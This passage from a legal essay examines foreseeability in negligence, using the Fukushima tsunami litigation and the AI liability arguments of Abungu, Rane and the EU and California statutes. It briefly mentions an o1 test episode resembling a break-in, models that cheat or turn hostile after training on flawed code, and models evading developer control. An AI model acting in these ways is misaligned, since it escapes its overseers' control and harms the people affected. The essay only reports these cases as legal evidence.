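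The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) sets out what TEPCO had known. In July 2002 a government committee of specialists estimated a 20 per cent chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, capable of causing a large tsunami, would happen somewhere along the Japan Trench within 30 years. The last such earthquake had struck off the coast further north in 1896, but the committee thought the next could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 a TEPCO affiliate used this forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.707 metres at the south-east of the station site, with water up to 2.6 metres deep around the buildings. This is a grade 3 advance warning, and TEPCO certainly received it because it had ordered the calculation.

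TEPCO considered countermeasures but postponed them and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast. The company had not built any when the tsunami came.

| Date | Case | Outcome | View of the 2002 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Criminal trial, Tokyo District Court | Three executives acquitted | Not reliable enough |
| September 2020 | Residents against the state, Sendai High Court | State liable | A minister could have foreseen a tsunami above the site by the end of 2002 |
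| June 2022 | Residents against the state, Supreme Court | State not liable | Not decided |
| July 2022 | Shareholders against executives, Tokyo District Court | Four to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen | Scientifically reliable |
| January 2023 | Criminal appeal, Tokyo High Court | Acquittals upheld | Not reliable enough |
| March 2025 | Criminal appeal, Supreme Court | Acquittals final | No sign of a "realistic possibility" of a giant tsunami |
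| June 2025 | Shareholders' case, Tokyo High Court | Order to pay cancelled | Worth respecting, but too weak a basis for immediate works |

The Supreme Court decided the June 2022 case on causation, although Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023) reports that it found the disaster unforeseeable. Japanese power companies protected their plants by keeping the sea off the site, usually with a wall. The majority thought that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act, the company would have built a wall to stop the wave in the 2008 calculation. The earthquake that caused the real tsunami had a tsunami magnitude of 9.1, compared with about 8.2 in the forecast. The tsunami left water up to 5.5 metres deep around the buildings and also came in from the east, where the calculation had shown no flooding. The wall would therefore probably not have prevented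 the accident. One judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented.

The defendants in the criminal case were three former executives, Tsunehisa Katsumata, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto. Prosecutors declined to charge them, but a citizens' panel twice voted to overrule the prosecutors, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, the newsletter of a group critical of nuclear power. The charges included the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation. The trial judges reasoned that by then the only sure way to prevent the accident would have been to stop the reactors, and that only a very firm forecast would have obliged executives to do that. Katsumata died before the case ended. Maeda (2025), a Japanese criminal lawyer, writes in the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* that the final acquittals were to be expected from earlier rulings on negligence.

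The judges in the 2022 shareholders' case considered the cheaper precaution of making the buildings and the rooms with vital equipment watertight. They also thought the possible harm justified a stricter standard, because a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation", as quoted in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). On appeal, the Tokyo High Court dismissed the whole claim, which the shareholders had raised to 23.4 trillion yen. Yoichiro Hamabe, a law professor who prefers the 2022 ruling, explains in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* that the appeal judges pointed to scientific uncertainty and to the fact that the government's own disaster planners had not adopted the forecast. He replies that the executives had received the information and looked for other experts to justify a delay.

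The disagreement is partly about how firm a forecast has to be, which depends on what people are being asked to do. The committee put the chance of an earthquake on any particular stretch of the trench at about 6 per cent in 30 years, or roughly 2 per cent in ten. If TEPCO stood to lose 13.3 trillion yen, a precaution certain to work would have been worth about 270 billion yen over those ten years. Even if the executives thought the forecast had only a one in ten chance of being right, the precaution would still have been worth 27 billion yen. That would have been a generous budget for watertight doors and some generators on higher ground, but far too little to cover closing the whole station for several years.

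By this reasoning, the criminal courts could reasonably acquit the executives, and the 2022 judges were still right that the executives should have done something. It is less certain that watertight doors would have held against water twice as deep as expected, so the executives may have been careless without causing the accident. Japan's science ministry (MEXT, 2026) summarises another ruling, in which judges held that a tsunami above the level of the site was foreseeable but not highly so, and that the accident would probably have happened even if the government had acted.

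The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court. Lower courts have mostly followed its 2022 ruling in favour of the state. On 2 September 2026, a court in Osaka rejected another claim against the government but ordered TEPCO to pay some of the evacuees a total of about 90 million yen (Zhang, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable, so TEPCO has to compensate victims without proof of negligence. The argument about the forecast was therefore mostly unnecessary for the residents' claims against the company.

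### Novel failures and the companies' defence

Lawyers for AI companies can argue that a harm was unforeseeable because the system is unpredictable even to its makers. Yavar Bathaee asked in 2018, as Abungu recounts, how a court could expect an ordinary reasonable person to foresee what a model will do if the people who built it can't. Other scholars think a system that learns and acts on its own breaks the link between any human decision and the harm. A user's actions may also break that link. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and Tesla argued after a fatal crash that a driver using its Autopilot system should have been paying attention.

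Abungu replies that companies chose the unpredictability. Engineers decide what to specify and what to leave to the training process, and he calls these decisions "abstraction choices". Developers could have used simpler models that people can interpret, such as decision trees, but preferred the accuracy of large neural networks. He concludes that they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense.

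Much of his argument is sound, but he exaggerates how much choice companies have about opacity. Nobody can write a decision tree that will hold a conversation or manage a hospital's timetable, so the alternative to an opaque agent is usually no agent. Companies still choose whether to release the agent, what it may control and whether a person has to approve its actions. A court can judge those decisions without settling whether neural networks had to be opaque.

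His proposal is fairly modest. States such as Oregon already assume that a duty exists, and he would leave their law alone. States such as Iowa let a judge set the duty aside for policy reasons, and he would allow that only in extraordinary circumstances. He would change the law most in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each case before finding a duty. There, a developer would owe a duty to anyone its agent physically or mentally injures through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (pursuing goals its makers did not intend).

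Abungu gives the example of a hospital AI agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. At present the developer might keep the case from a jury by persuading a New York judge that nobody could have anticipated this particular scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go to a jury. The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care, or that the chain of events was too unexpected to make the developer liable, because Abungu leaves the rules on breach and scope as they are.

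In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Sunayana Rane argues that the companies best able to foresee how an AI system will cause harm have the least reason to look, while ordinary users can't foresee it at all. People tend to assume that a fluent system understands the world as they do. Rane cites an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise the snow behind them. A person looking only at the results would have had no reason to suspect this.

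Rane would have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously hurt someone. A company could rebut the presumptions by publishing detailed tests, letting independent groups repeat them and releasing the data. This would give companies a reason to look for problems. But the second presumption would cover self-driving cars, including any that are safer than human drivers, and most medical uses.

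Rane also writes, incorrectly, that the main developers publish no tests of how their models could go wrong. OpenAI's system cards contain many such results, including the o1 episode that resembles the Hugging Face break-in. A better complaint is that the companies choose which tests to run and which to publish.

Abungu's proposal would help plaintiffs whose cases a judge would otherwise dismiss, while Rane's would help those who get to trial but can't show what the company knew. The second problem is probably more common in cases about chatbots or agents.

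Defence lawyers worry instead that juries judge by hindsight. Stegmaier and Alexander write that many people expect all technological problems to be "foreseeable and fixable", and that jurors find it much easier to imagine themselves as a grieving parent than as a technology executive. They also think judges let doubtful claims by sympathetic plaintiffs go to trial because an appeal court can correct the mistake later. Both lawyers represent the kind of company that gets sued, but the experiments on hindsight support part of their argument. Judges know that hindsight is a danger, but warning jurors about it hardly helps.

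Companies have had mixed success arguing that users' mistakes broke the chain of causation. Rane says the jury in the Tesla case found this argument unconvincing, but the jurors put two-thirds of the blame on the driver while still ordering Tesla to pay a large sum. Other people's mistakes reduce a company's share of the blame, but seldom remove it if those mistakes were easy to foresee. A driver's attention was likely to wander when the car was doing most of the driving.

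Strict liability would avoid much of this. Under a bill like the one introduced in Rhode Island, a developer could have to pay for some injuries no matter how careful it had been. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that it is too early to rely heavily on any form of liability, because the technology is poorly understood and judges without technical expertise could shape it in ways nobody intended. But strict liability is arguably easier than negligence for judges to apply to a poorly understood technology, because they would not have to work out what a careful developer would have done.

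### Foreseeable risk in the new statutes

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some AI companies to look for foreseeable risks before any harm occurs. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must consider both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider of such a system would find it hard to argue that this definition excludes a lonely teenager's reliance on it.

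The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The term covers actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on matters such as public health and security that can spread widely through products built on a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

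- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and the state can fine them for breaking their own published rules. The law does not define "foreseeable". The break-in at Hugging Face fits the list but injured nobody, so it would meet the law's threshold only if the damage exceeded $1 billion. An ordinary negligence claim has no such threshold.

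### What a documented warning can prove in an AI case

Asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol are often cited to argue that AI harms are foreseeable, but such lists suffer from selection bias, and harms that companies caused in other industries are not evidence about a particular model. Betley and colleagues' finding that training on flawed code can make a model hostile to humans surprised even specialists. The older cases support a narrower conclusion, that nobody should accept a claim of surprise without checking the files. In court, the plaintiff still has to find a warning that this kind of system could cause this kind of harm.

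Finding a documented warning does not establish what the defendant should have done about it. The warning that "AI could help people carry out cyberattacks" is true and well documented, but an engineer can't tell from it which test to stop or which network connection to close. At Fukushima, the calculation gave the wave's height to the nearest millimetre, and judges still disagreed about whether it required a wall, watertight doors or a shutdown. A general warning may be enough for a duty of care, especially under Abungu's rule. To prove a breach, a plaintiff usually needs a particular precaution, its likely cost and some reason to think it would have worked. The o1 system card comes closer than most warnings to identifying a precaution, because better isolation of the next test is an obvious response to it.

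A published list of risks is weaker evidence that a company knew of a danger than it seems. Anthropic's warning to investors that AI systems might act harmfully on their own doesn't prove that anyone there thought a particular product was likely to do so. A lawyer may have written the warning, and an engineer who could have prevented the harm may never have read it. A reported test result is much better evidence, because someone at the company must have seen the event.

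But plaintiffs in a negligence case don't have to prove that the company knew of the danger, only that it should have known, and under *Borel* a manufacturer should know whatever an expert would know. A risk list may therefore matter less as evidence of what the company knew than as evidence that experts had considered the danger.

The companies' favourite argument, that harm from an unpredictable system is unforeseeable, is the weakest. If an agent does something harmful once in every 100,000 tasks, the company should expect about 500 harmful acts over 50 million tasks, even if nobody can say in advance which tasks they will be. Insurers can't predict which houses will burn down, but they know roughly how many will. Similarly, a developer that knows its model sometimes cheats, or sometimes gives dangerous advice in long conversations, can foresee the harm without being able to say when it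 will happen. Burton reached the same conclusion about infected blood.

This reply works only for kinds of failure that somebody has observed or could reasonably have inferred, and an unpredictable system may also fail in an entirely new way. A court might then treat the new failure like the eruption in *Doughty*, as different from the known danger. Knowing that a system is unpredictable also gives little help in estimating how often it will fail. If the rate in the example were one in ten billion, a reasonable developer could know about the danger and still release the agent.

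### Whether liability discourages candour

If plaintiffs can use a company's published warnings against it, the company has a reason to publish fewer of them. It also has a reason not to run the tests, just as Meta and Purdue had a reason not to do their own research. In *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, Boies Schiller Flexner expects plaintiffs to argue that AI companies knew, or should have known, about emotional dependence on chatbots and the reinforcement of delusions, yet failed to warn adequately. A system card describing those risks would be obvious evidence for that argument.

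The law also gives companies reasons to disclose risks. A clear warning to users is a defence against the claim that a company failed to warn them. Companies that sell shares can be sued over risks they leave out, which probably explains much of the length of Anthropic's list. Avoiding knowledge of a risk doesn't reliably protect a company, because courts ask what it should have known, and the new European directive allows judges to draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose. Under SB 53 the largest developers have to publish their assessments, and the state can penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

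Liability probably does little to discourage general warnings, which are easy to publish and prove little. It is more likely to discourage precise ones, such as a measured rate of harmful answers in conversations with teenagers. Parents and regulators would learn far more from such a rate, but a plaintiff could also use it as the probability in Hand's formula.

Legislators could give that kind of evidence some protection, as American courts already do with repairs. A plaintiff generally can't use a staircase repair made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because owners might otherwise leave the staircase broken. Rane suggests safe harbours (protection from liability) in extraordinary or low-risk cases for companies that volunteer information about dangerous behaviour. SB 813, a Californian bill proposed in 2025, would have protected developers who met an outside body's standards.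 The danger is that companies would learn to produce the right paperwork, which AI Frontiers calls "accountability theatre".

TEPCO's 2008 calculation was good work, and it would be foolish to punish a company for ordering one like it. Legal protection for such calculations would let engineers make more of them without fear. But if the law also protected the decision to set the result aside for three years, the calculation would have helped no one.
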